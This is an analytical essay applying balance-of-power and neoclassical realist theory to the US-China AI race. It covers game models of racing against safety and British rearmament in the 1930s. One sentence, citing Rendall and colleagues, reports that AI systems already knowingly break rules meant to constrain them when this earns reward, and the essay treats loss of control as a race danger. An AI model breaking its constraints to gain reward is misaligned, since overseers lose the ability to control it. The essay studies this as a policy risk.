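# Why states might underreact or overreact to an AI race

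## What balance-of-power theory expects and why domestic politics matters

An AI race is a competition between states to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) before their rivals do. The main competitors today are the United States and China. Scholars of international relations have long expected that when one state grows stronger, others will counter it by building up their own power (internal balancing) or forming alliances (external balancing). The historical record fits this expectation only loosely. Some governments have watched a dangerous rival arm for years and done little about it. Others have answered a modest danger with measures that cost more, or carried more risk, than the evidence at the time justified.

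The American and Chinese governments have both announced that they mean to lead the world in AI, and their armed forces want much the same things from it. But *Algorithmic Bipolarity* (Şahin 2026) contrasts an American military that relies on private firms, which can object to a project or walk away from it, with a Chinese leadership that moves civilian technology into its armed forces with little friction. On this point, China speeds up while the United States holds back, although both face the same rivalry.

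### Structural realism and its limits

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the balancing expectation its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). His approach, called structural realism or neorealism, starts from anarchy, meaning only that no government stands above the states. A state in danger can't count on anyone to rescue it, so it has to look after itself. Relative power, or how much power a state has compared with others, is therefore what counts. If two neighbours start with equal armies and one doubles its army while the other triples its own, the first has become relatively weaker.

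Waltz expected states to balance against a stronger power and to imitate whatever has worked for their most successful rivals, in weapons and in organisation. Meibauer, Desmaele and colleagues (2020), in *Forum*, a set of short essays on the state of realist theory, describe this as a process of selection. Competition rewards some behaviour and punishes other behaviour, but a government can still ignore it and suffer for it later. Imitation also doesn't make rivals identical, because each state adds the borrowed practice to institutions it already has, and the people who run those institutions have their own interests to protect. By this reasoning, the trailing state in an AI race would pour resources into catching up and copy the leader's methods, while the leader would work to keep its lead.

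Waltz did not claim to know whether any particular government would do this. He wrote that his theory could identify the pressures on states, but not "just how, and how effectively" they would respond. Because foreign policy has domestic as well as external causes, he thought it was not self-contained enough to be the subject of a proper theory. Tudor Onea, writing with Meibauer and colleagues, compares the problem to soccer, where people need to know the rules to follow a match but cannot work out the score from them.

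If the claim is that balances form in the long run, one state can fail to balance for a decade without refuting the theory, provided that other states balance or that the state eventually suffers for its inaction. This makes the theory hard to apply to a government that has to decide this year how much to spend on computing.

Other realists have tried to predict the behaviour of single states from the same premises. Rose (1998), in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, sorts them into two camps. Offensive realists think security is scarce, so a sensible state grabs any relative advantage it can. Defensive realists think security is often plentiful, so a sensible state can relax until a real threat appears, which is rare. An offensive realist would consider a crash programme in AI normal, while a defensive realist might well call it alarmist. So even before domestic politics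 comes in, realists disagree about what the international system requires of a state, and anyone who accuses a government of overreacting has already taken a side in this dispute.

Both camps also have trouble explaining why states in similar positions do not always act alike. Rose puts this fact at the centre of the case against purely external explanations.

### Pressure from outside, filtered at home

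Rose coined the term neoclassical realism for a group of books from the 1990s that tried to account for this fact while still treating power as central. On this view, a country's relative material power sets the outer limits of its foreign policy. Within those limits, power affects policy indirectly, through how leaders think and how the state's institutions work. Rose argues that theories based only on domestic politics have the opposite weakness, since very different political systems often behave alike in similar situations.

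Rose draws the sequence as external incentives, then internal factors, then foreign policy. The internal factors in the books under review are mostly of two sorts, what leaders perceive and what the state can mobilise, so the chain has four parts:

external pressure → leaders' perception → mobilisation → policy

Structural realists tend to assume that states reliably translate the distribution of power into policy. In the introduction to a 2009 volume on neoclassical realism, Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman describe this process as imperfect. They write that outcomes generally mirror the distribution of power over the long term, but that states rarely choose objectively efficient policies in the shorter term.

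States can respond poorly to shifts in power because their officials misperceive them. Aaron Friedberg studied how British officials assessed their country's relative decline between 1895 and 1905. Each department made its own assessment, and debates centred on simple numerical indicators that officials favoured because they were familiar, whether or not they measured the right thing. Policy was halting and inconsistent as a result. Randall Schweller's reading of Stalin in 1939 offers a starker case. Stalin counted France and Britain as a third great pole of power alongside Germany and the Soviet Union and expected a long war of attrition in the west, so he sided with Hitler when balancing against him would have been far safer. France then fell in weeks. Several of these scholars also find that leaders revise their picture of power in jumps, after a crisis or a war, and hardly at all in response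 to slow statistical trends. If that holds for AI, the same government could neglect it for a long time and then suddenly rush.

A government that sees the situation correctly can still fail to mobilise. After the Civil War the United States became perhaps the richest country in the world, but for decades it turned down most of its chances to extend its influence abroad. Fareed Zakaria explains this by distinguishing national power, meaning all of a country's resources, from state power, the part its government can extract. American presidents had only a tiny federal bureaucracy, so they could not raise the men or the money.

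The last step, from mobilisation to policy, can instead lead states to overreact. Leaders who need the public to make sacrifices may have to promote a larger conflict than they think necessary. Thomas Christensen argues that Truman in 1947 and Mao in 1958 both did this, using hostility between the United States and China to win support for a broader mobilisation.

Writers in the school use the term "foreign policy executive" for the head of government and the few ministers and officials who decide security policy. Taliaferro and his co-authors describe them as playing a game on two levels. They have to respond to the outside world while drawing resources from society, working through the institutions they have inherited and keeping the support of the people they depend on. Five domestic conditions affect how well they can do this. Four come from Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (2006), and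 Zakaria and Christensen did much of the early work on the other, extractive capacity.

- Elite consensus is agreement among leaders that a threat exists, how grave it is and how to meet it.
- Elite cohesion is the degree to which a leadership is free of lasting internal factions.
- Extractive capacity is the state's ability to draw money, people and materials from society for its own ends.
- Social cohesion is the degree to which groups in society accept the state's institutions and one another.
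- Regime vulnerability is the risk that a government falls, or loses control, if it demands sacrifices.

Schweller uses his four conditions to explain underbalancing, by which he means balancing too little or too badly against a dangerous rival that nobody can appease. Two of the conditions, consensus and cohesion, are easy to confuse. A close-knit cabinet can disagree about how dangerous a rival is, while a leadership split into factions may fully agree on the danger and still do nothing because no faction will let another run the response. Even when the other three conditions are favorable, regime vulnerability can stop a government that sees the threat and could raise the money but fears what would happen if it tried.

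Balancing theory is about how states respond to danger, while Rose's prediction is about ambition. Rose expects a state to seek more influence abroad eventually as its relative power rises, though weak states may take longer or go by a more roundabout route. Zakaria found that ambition does not always grow with danger. The United States of the late nineteenth century usually pulled back when it faced real threats and grew more active as it became more secure. So when a state that has recently become richer spends heavily on AI, it may be because it fears a rival or simply because it has the means. Spending figures alone can't distinguish these reasons.

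Rose concedes that these qualifications make the theory harder to falsify, calls this a serious weakness, and notes that critics might see the emphasis on perception as a "giant fudge factor" for explaining away awkward cases. The defence is that the theory specifies which domestic conditions matter and when, but this works only if analysts commit to an assessment of those conditions before looking at the policy they are supposed to explain.

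### From a theory of mistakes to a general theory

The early books mostly dealt with governments that responded wrongly. Nicholas Kitchen, another contributor to the forum edited by Meibauer and colleagues, borrows Schweller's phrase for this, a "theory of mistakes". The books use structural realism to determine how a state should have responded, and domestic politics only to explain why it responded differently. Under this approach, a state that balanced on time and in proportion needs no domestic explanation.

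Domestic politics is a natural explanation for underreaction and overreaction, but researchers can't test it by studying only failures. Most governments have a divided cabinet or a weak treasury at some point, so these conditions will turn up in cases of failure even if they didn't cause it. Researchers also have to check whether the governments that responded well were more united or better funded.

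Ripsman, Taliaferro and Lobell widened the claim in *Neoclassical realist theory of international politics* (2016), arguing that the approach is much more than an extension of Waltz. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, they want it to cover everything from behaviour in a short crisis to long-run change in the international system. In this version, domestic conditions shape good decisions as well as bad ones. Kitchen explains that in their model, leaders' images of the world, strategic culture, relations between state and society, and domestic institutions all affect how a government perceives its situation, makes decisions and implements them. The policies of different states then interact to produce the pressure that each state faces in the next round. Kitchen also notes that in 2009 the three had approvingly quoted Waltz on the line between foreign policy and international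 politics, but by 2016 they thought the line "largely overdrawn".

The later version is useful for understanding a race partly because it includes feedback, and in a race each side's policy is the other side's external pressure. It also treats the influence of domestic politics as a matter of degree. The clearer and graver a threat is, the fewer options a government has and the less domestic politics matters, while a more permissive outside world gives it more influence. This gives a reason to expect wide differences between countries whenever a danger is real but hard to assess, whereas the early studies of mistakes only let us judge a response after the fact.

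### Frontier AI as a source of power

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments care that these models are general-purpose because the chips, data and computing centres behind them can raise economic output and also help an army to sort intelligence, find targets and make decisions faster. A new missile adds to only one kind of strength. Şahin collects statements in which leaders treat AI this way. Donald Trump promised to "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in its core technologies, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. These statements are good evidence of perception, the second part of the chain, but poor evidence of the later parts, since a leader can say such things and then fund very little.

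Few scholars have applied neoclassical realism to AI directly, and Şahin's article is one of the fuller attempts. Şahin asks why the American and Chinese militaries organise AI so differently when they face similar pressures. Both want to fuse data from many sensors, connect those sensors quickly to weapons, build autonomous systems and speed up command, which Şahin calls convergence. In Şahin's account, the pressures pass through four domestic filters: the type of political regime, the ties between state and industry, strategic culture together with leaders' perceptions, and the rules on who owns and may use data. The American filters produce a networked model in which companies, universities and government agencies share the work, while the Chinese filters produce a state-centred model with central planning and a policy of merging civilian and military development.

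Şahin's design explains the form of a country's response, so it would classify two countries with the same centralised model the same way even if one spent ten times as much as the other. The article does address pace, arguing that concerns about legitimacy and democratic oversight affect how fast the American military moves, and that China's structure allows faster and larger-scale adoption. But its evidence comes largely from official strategies and policy documents, which record what governments intend. Şahin does not compare budgets or rates of deployment with the size of the threat, and some such comparison is needed to say that either country is doing too little or too much. Much of the American evidence also concerns older and narrower systems, such as software that picks out objects in drone footage, and frontier models may not follow the same path.

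One difference that Şahin attributes to the domestic filters may not need a domestic explanation. In Şahin's account, the United States wants AI to preserve its military lead, while China wants AI to overturn the existing ranking. A structural realist could explain this by the two countries' positions alone, because leading states generally want to keep the existing ranking and challengers want to change it.

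## How to tell an underreaction from an overreaction

Anyone who says that a government did too little or too much about a rival is assuming a right amount, usually without stating it. Two American political scientists have tried to define that amount, one for states that do too little and the other for errors in either direction. Both were thinking of armies, fleets and missiles, where the danger comes from the other side, whereas some of the danger from AI may come from building it.

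### What counts as too little

Schweller calls a state's weak response to a dangerous rival that nobody can appease "underbalancing" only if the state's own efforts are "essential to deter or defeat" that rival. R. McKay Stangler quotes the full definition in a review for E-International Relations.

Each condition rules out some apparent underreactions. If the rival isn't dangerous, ignoring it is correct. If a concession would satisfy the rival, a bargain may be better than arming. If an ally would stop the rival anyway, or if nothing the state does could change the result, standing aside may be prudent. In Schweller's terms, a state "overbalances" when it mistakes a harmless neighbour for an aggressor, and "nonbalances" when it leaves others to oppose the rival, tries diplomacy or keeps its distance.

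Spending alone does not show whether a government is underreacting or overreacting. In his article "Unanswered Threats", Schweller (2004) counts states that respond to a threat in "paltry and imprudent ways" as underbalancing, so a government can underbalance by spending heavily on the wrong things.

The hardest condition to check is whether anyone could appease the rival. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, separates greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but deterrence can backfire with an insecure one because of the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes this as the problem that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Those others then respond in kind. Schweller accepts that leaders who underestimate a revolutionary power allow it to make gains, and that leaders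 who treat a power with limited aims as a revolutionary one may turn it into one.

### What counts as the right amount

Glaser (2004) proposes a broader test in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, based on whether the buildup was the state's best way to achieve security and protect its other vital interests, given its environment. If it was, the state was right to arm, even if this provoked a war, since every other option was worse. If it wasn't, the buildup was "suboptimal" because it reduced the state's own security and made war unnecessarily likely. The test also covers inaction. Thomas Pankratz, who reviewed the article for the Austrian Ministry of Defence, points out that by this reasoning a state risks its safety if it fails to arm when its environment makes arming necessary.

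Glaser applied the test to several buildups of the twentieth century, including the German navy from 1898, the German army just before the First World War, the Japanese and American navies between the wars, and the American nuclear arsenal in the Cold War. By Pankratz's account, nearly all of them failed. This could be because great powers usually arm badly or because the test is strict, and there is some reason to suspect the test is strict. Glaser leans towards defensive realism, and an offensive realist would probably find that more of the buildups passed. Because all the cases are arms races, they are also a poor guide to how often states err by failing to arm.

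A buildup may provoke the rival, so the calculation should include the rival's response. Jervis gives a small example of how easily officials leave part of this out. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The author concluded that Britain should build, because the worst outcome was being the only side without a railway. He never mentioned that neither side might build, and Jervis thinks this omission strongly biased the analysis.

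How strongly a state needs to react also depends on how large a loss it could survive. Jervis argues that states that can survive being cheated can wait and see instead of matching every move a rival makes. When American officials debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets built the bomb first. Both sides could agree about how fast Soviet scientists were working and still disagree about whether a crash programme was an overreaction.

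### The problem of hindsight

A decision should be judged by what leaders could have known when they made it. An overreaction is therefore a response that used more resources or created more danger than the threat warranted, given the information available at the time. This standard is hard to stick to. Stangler thinks Schweller never quite overcomes the objection that underbalancing is easy to diagnose afterwards. Schweller concedes that reading a rival's intentions from its conduct is "a very tricky business" while events are still unfolding, but insists that the framework can guide analysis in real time. Stangler also points out that Schweller denies that Neville Chamberlain's reading of Hitler was a product of misperception, then a paragraph later accuses Chamberlain of hubris for thinking he knew Hitler's intentions.

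Outcomes can mislead in both directions. After a response works, the evidence that it was needed tends to disappear, because ten years later a rival who backed down looks like one who never meant any harm. A response that provokes the rival can seem justified afterward, since the officials who armed can point to the rival's arms. A good outcome also doesn't show that a risk was sensible, since a government that takes a one-in-five risk of disaster will avoid disaster four times out of five.

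AI makes it harder to reconstruct what leaders could have known. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could make different but defensible estimates of the same rivalry. Showing that a government overreacted therefore requires evidence that its leaders ignored or distorted information they had, not just that its estimate proved wrong.

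### When speed is itself a danger

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to build AI: a rival may win anyway, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI they have built. Glaser's test applies to the first two with little change, because both come from the rival. But loss of control would threaten even a state with no rival. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so earns them a reward.

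A government can overreact to the rival and underreact to the technology at the same time. An emergency programme that drops safety testing to save three months would do both. Underreacting to the technology can also have a benefit. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as science fiction. Policymakers would then underrate the danger of losing control, but they would also be less likely to start a preventive war over a rival's programme.

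Moving faster does not necessarily add to the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competing laboratories (not states) and separates two hazards. One comes from using a model of a given capability and builds up month by month. The other comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties and builds up with each step in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers both. A slower laboratory reaches each level of capability knowing more but spends longer there, so delay helps only if the laboratory learns quickly enough to offset the longer exposure.

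In Gan's main scenario, learning is quick enough. Three laboratories take 18 months to race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited how much computing power each could put into research, the race would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also works through a case with a 25 percent chance. The comparisons between policies are more informative than the absolute risks. For example, a rule that made every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing on safety, but left them free to race, would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 percent to about 54 percent.

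Laboratories race because each gets the whole benefit of its speed but bears only part of the risk this creates. A state is in much the same position. It has more people to protect than a company does, but it still has little reason to count the harm an accident would do to people in other countries.

### The precipice model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

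A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means that skill matters a lot and skimping on safety gives a team little advantage.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it has also made its AI more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop trimming when the two effects balance:

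*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity falls by half, both teams choose complete safety. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

More information generally increases the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. For two teams at full enmity with *μ* = 2, their formulas give no risk if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, about 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and about 42 percent if every team knows all capabilities. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins and takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a narrow lead means few precautions. But when enmity and *μ* are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.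 Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field.

Enmity is the difficult variable for governments because it measures how bad leaders think a rival's victory would be. Leaders who exaggerate how bad it would be will cut safety too far, even if they judge the rival's strength correctly. Better intelligence about a close rival wouldn't necessarily calm them.

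The model leaves out a lot, including any way for teams to pause, bargain or spend more. Later work lets players adjust as they go. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the firms are level, both pause as long as their capabilities are not too far ahead of safety, and race once that gap is large, which suggests that the time for restraint is early. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study, adds shared catastrophic risks to a series of game models and concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

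In the laboratory experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. The precipice model, in which a leader with a narrow margin becomes careless, does not predict this. If officials behave like the participants, a government that wrongly believes it is behind will take risks that its real position doesn't call for.

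### An illustrative calculation

Glaser's test and the danger of speed fit into one rule. Acceleration pays if:

(gain in chance of leading × value of the lead) > (added accident chance × loss from an accident) + cost

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a programme raises a state's chance of leading by 10 percentage points and that leading is worth 50 units. The expected gain is 5 units. The programme also adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would do the state 200 units of harm, an expected loss of 4 units, and it costs 1 unit to run. The gain equals the combined loss and running cost, so a sensible government could adopt the programme or reject it. The table shows what happens when officials get something wrong, or when the rival responds.

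| Case | Balance officials see | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|
| All estimates correct | 0 | 0 |
| Officials put the gain at 15 points; it is 10 | +2.5 | 0 |
| Officials ignore accidents | +4 | 0 |
| Officials put the gain at 5 points; it is 20 | −2.5 | +5 |
| Rival matches the effort, so the gain is 0 | 0 | −5 |

The optimists who see 15 points lose nothing by approving this programme, but they would also accept a hastier version that adds 3.25 points of accident risk. That version breaks even on their figures but actually loses 2.5 units. Leaders who have to sell a programme to the public, as Truman did in Christensen's account, have a motive to quote the higher number. Officials who ignore accidents would go further and spend up to 5 units on a programme that is worth 1.

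The officials who believe the gain is 5 points, when the true gain is 20, turn down a programme that would have left the country 5 units better off. Whether they underreacted or had bad luck depends on what evidence they had for the higher figure.

The rival's reply does the most damage. If the rival's own programme also adds 2 points of accident risk, and an accident anywhere hurts everyone, the loss grows from 5 units to 9. But whether the first state overreacted depends on why the rival accelerated. If the rival was going to accelerate anyway, a state that holds back loses 10 points of its chance of leading, and accelerating wins them back, so the programme breaks even again. An observer would see two states accelerating whether the first state had overreacted and set off the race or had made a reasonable reply. The missing line in the Seistan memorandum is the same problem. If the gain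 were 12 points, each government would gain 1 unit by moving alone, but both would end up 9 units worse off if they both moved.

### What the race is for

Officials argue about every number in that sum, but theorists disagree most about the value of the lead. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, none of the governments and companies competing for supremacy has a clear vision of what winning looks like.

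One view is that the race has a single decisive lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider a state that alone controls superintelligence and uses it to locate nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or to build an impenetrable missile defence. Nuclear deterrence would stop working, and that state would hold what they call a "strategic monopoly" on power. If the lead is therefore worth 500 units instead of 50, raising the chance of winning it by one percentage point justifies the whole cost of the programme above. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this to its limit: if leaders see the loss from coming second as infinite, they rationally dismantle their safeguards to go faster. Hardly any effort would then be an overreaction, and a moderate one would be an underreaction.

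Hendrycks and colleagues do not recommend a dash for monopoly, though. They expect rivals to notice the attempt and sabotage it, by cyberattack or in the extreme by striking data centres, so it would gain nothing. Their position depends on sabotage being fairly easy. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that cyberattacks would work, and find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

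Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, losing control of it would be both worse and more likely. Suppose the lead is worth 500 units and an accident now means a loss of 2,000. If the programme adds 2 percentage points of accident risk, it is still worthwhile, with an expected benefit of 50 units and expected losses of 41. If it adds 3 points, expected losses rise to 61 and it is no longer worthwhile. Nobody knows how to measure accident risk precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

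Others doubt that there is a decisive lead to win. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and some analysts expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China. Four are to invent, to put AI to use in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through the economy, and to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should want to avoid. Kahl and Mitre consider the American lead in invention narrow and its position in the other races weaker, and they doubt that arriving first will decide much once many countries have access to similar models.

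If the original 50 units are split into 20 for invention, 20 for adoption and 10 for exports, a 10-point gain in invention is worth only 2 units against a loss of 5, so the training programme that broke even before is now an overreaction. A programme that raises the chance of leading in adoption by 10 points, costs 1 unit and adds no accident risk returns 2 units, so a government that skips it is underreacting. The same government could easily make both mistakes in one budget. The assumption that adoption adds no risk is generous, particularly for armed forces. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race would speed up the automation of warfare, including decisions about nuclear launches, and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis.

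A contest with several prizes isn't necessarily calmer than a contest with one. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, sorts arms races by what states compete for. In a latent race, they compete for enabling resources such as chips, computing power and talent. In a conventional race, they compete for deployable weapons, and in an existential race, for national or regime survival. The thesis associates latent races most closely with paths to war, while existential races can paradoxically give rivals a reason to cooperate. It classifies today's competition over AI as mainly latent, and argues that leaders help turn it into an arms race by calling it one.

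## Disagreement among leaders: Britain in the 1930s

Officials have to agree on many estimates before they can decide how hard to race, and a government that can't agree often takes a small step instead. Schweller traces part of this failure to a lack of elite consensus. According to Stangler's review for E-International Relations, elite consensus and cohesion mainly affect whether a state is willing to balance, while social cohesion and regime vulnerability mainly affect whether it can extract the resources to do so.

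### What leaders have to agree on

Leaders first have to agree that a threat exists. If some of them doubt it, delay is likely, because a sceptic can ask for another review without having to win the argument. Leaders also have to agree which rival poses the threat. Ministers with three possible rivals in mind will probably spread their preparations too thinly to be ready for any of them.

Leaders may also disagree about urgency. Officials who expect a war in ten years want research and new factories, while officials who expect one in two years want weapons now. If they compromise, they may buy weapons without the spares and reserves needed to keep fighting with them. Finally, leaders may disagree about the remedy, which could be arms, allies, concessions to the rival or some mixture. The easiest compromise is to give each camp part of what it wants, but the parts can work against each other.

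These disagreements compound. If leaders have an 80 percent chance of agreeing at each of the four steps, they have only about a 41 percent chance of agreeing at all of them. People also do not take the steps in order, because a minister who dislikes the remedy has a motive to doubt the threat. American politicians now disagree about AI at several of these steps.

Consensus alone doesn't predict a buildup, because leaders can also agree to do little, so a prediction needs to specify what they agree on. Luke Herrington, who reviewed the same book for E-International Relations, notes that Schweller considers consensus insufficient for appropriate balancing.

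Elite cohesion describes relations among leaders, separate from their views of the rival. Herrington lists divisions of party, religion, ideology and culture, as well as rivalry between government departments with their own goals and constituents. In the worst case, a faction may work with the enemy to get ahead at home. French leaders were clearly divided between 1877 and 1898. Republicans resisted higher military spending partly because they feared that a stronger army would help royalists and the Church regain power, even if they believed that Germany was dangerous. After 1898 the royalists and the Church lost influence, the economy grew quickly, and France began to balance against Germany more sensibly, though its leaders had split into camps again by the 1930s.

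A rough way to tell the two conditions apart is to ask whether the two sides would still have quarrelled without a rival state. French republicans and royalists would have kept quarrelling. Most of the British politicians who argued about Germany in the 1930s would have stopped, and many changed sides as the evidence changed. But the British armed services would still have quarrelled with the finance ministry, as they had throughout the 1920s.

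### The Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British government told its armed forces to plan as if the empire would not fight a great war for ten years. Duncan Weldon, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*, describes something of a cross-party consensus on holding down defence spending over the next decade. The First World War had raised government debt from around 25 percent of national income to around 135 percent, and interest cost more than £300 million a year. Winston Churchill, later the loudest advocate of rearmament, was finance minister (Chancellor of the Exchequer) from 1924 to 1929. He expected a long peace, wanted to cut income tax, and reduced defence spending from about 3 percent of national income to 2.7 percent.

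The government agreed in 1919 to assume that Britain would fight no great war for ten years, but its departments disagreed about what this meant for preparations. Crafts (2012), in *UK Defence News, 1920-1938*, recounts how the navy and air force argued in 1923 that if no great war would come before 1929, they should be fully ready by 1929. The Treasury, the finance ministry, took the rule to mean that nobody needed to prepare for a great war at all, and by 1925 the Cabinet had accepted the Treasury's version. In 1928 Churchill persuaded the government's defence planners to restart the ten years each day, so the date by which the services had to be ready stayed ten years away instead of getting closer each year, as it would have under their reading.

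This was not underbalancing in Schweller's sense, because for most of the period Britain faced no dangerous rival that needed stopping. But it did make a later buildup harder. According to *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the official history of British war production, Rolls-Royce would have given up making aircraft engines in the mid-1930s if orders for one of its models had not arrived.

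The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan attacked Manchuria, but said the armed services must not take this as a reason to spend more without regard to the economic crisis. They mostly couldn't spend more. By Crafts's figures, defence spending was £103.0 million in the financial year that began that April and £113.9 million two years later. Ministers had agreed that the old assumption was wrong but had not agreed on what should replace it.

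### Which rival, and how soon

Japan had caused the initial alarm, but by mid-1933 British officials were again discussing Germany as a potential enemy. A new Defence Requirements Committee, which included senior civil servants and the service chiefs, reviewed what the armed forces lacked. *To Engage China, or Balance It?* (Layton 2018) dates the choice of Germany as the main concern to early 1934. Japan still threatened the empire in Asia, and after 1935 Italy also looked like a probable enemy.

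The committee wanted £77 million over five years to fill the worst gaps, and the Cabinet cut this to £57 million. In the spring of 1934 Stanley Baldwin, who became prime minister the next year, announced that Britain would match Germany in the air, but ministers weren't yet ready to pay for that. Even in May 1935, after two colleagues had visited the Continent and come back convinced that Hitler was serious, the government's immediate response was to add £1 million.

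The early air programmes were a politically safe compromise. They were meant to reassure voters and impress Berlin and Rome, so they put the money into first-line aircraft, meaning those in service with squadrons, and skimped on reserves. Such a force looks strong when ministers report its size to Parliament, but it can't keep fighting for long. Air force planners had a better reason to go slowly, because fast all-metal monoplanes were still in development and they didn't want to fill squadrons with aircraft that would soon be obsolete.

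By 1936 few leaders denied the danger of war, but they disagreed sharply about how soon it might come. That July Churchill, who was out of office, suggested declaring a state of "emergency preparations" and giving arms makers up to 30 percent of industrial capacity. Neville Chamberlain, who was Chancellor until he became prime minister in 1937, did not think war was imminent. *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (Tinline, 2026) quotes a private letter in which he feared that following Churchill would damage British trade for generations.

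Tinline treats this as a clash between a horror of war and a horror of defeat. The opposition Labour Party had a version of the same dispute. At its 1936 conference, Hugh Dalton argued for rearmament, while the party leader, Clement Attlee, feared that militarism could bring fascism to Britain. Both could see what Hitler was doing, and their positions later converged, which suggests a lack of consensus more than a lack of cohesion.

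### Money as the fourth arm

The Treasury argued for slower rearmament on military grounds. In 1938 the Chancellor argued that Britain could not hope to match an aggressor in a lightning war, so its chance of winning lay in outlasting Germany in a long one. That would take sound finances, healthy exports and industry in good order, which made finance a "fourth arm" of defence beside the navy, army and air force. Arming too fast could therefore exhaust Britain and lose it a long war, though arming too slowly could lose it a short one.

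The worry was reasonable. Pischedda cites an estimate that, without American aid, Britain would have run out of money for the war in March 1941. Weldon adds that the Treasury worried less about the cost of borrowing than about running short of workers and factories.

But ministers never measured how much rearmament the economy could stand. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938* points out that they also did not take the unemployed into account, who still numbered more than a million and a half at the end of 1937. Ministers raised the financial ceiling whenever they became frightened enough. Income tax rose from 22.5 percent in 1934 to 37.5 percent in 1939, and the £400 million defence loan launched in 1937 was doubled in 1939. So the ceiling reflected a judgement about how much economic risk to run, which depended on how soon ministers expected a war.

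Official assumptions made a real labour shortage worse. By September 1938 the aircraft industry employed just over 60,000 people, and Ernest Lemon, a railway engineer in charge of aircraft production, calculated that the current programme would need more than 180,000 by January. That meant adding about 30,000 workers a month, half the existing workforce, when firms could absorb new labour at a rate of only 8 percent. Lemon's answer was to have the main firms pass at least 35 percent of outstanding orders to subcontractors. Until then the Air Staff had accepted the view that only experienced aircraft makers could do the work. By the end of the year the industry was beating its own programme. An earlier decision to subcontract might have brought some of that output forward, though nobody can say how much.

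### The quarrel between the services

The question of which rival mattered most also arose in disputes over budgets. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, wanted a fleet that could deter Japan in Asia and fight Germany at home at the same time. That meant 20 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and 100 cruisers by 1942, up from 15 and 50 in 1934. The air force wanted to keep pace with Germany. The army's claim to funds depended on whether Britain would fight on the Continent, and the government had no plans for a land war in Europe until the spring of 1939.

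At first the government divided defence money between the three armed services under a doctrine of "balanced" allocation, which let it avoid choosing between them. Air defence did not get a clear first claim on funds until 1938. Early that year the Cabinet limited the navy to £410 million over three years, well short of what the admirals wanted.

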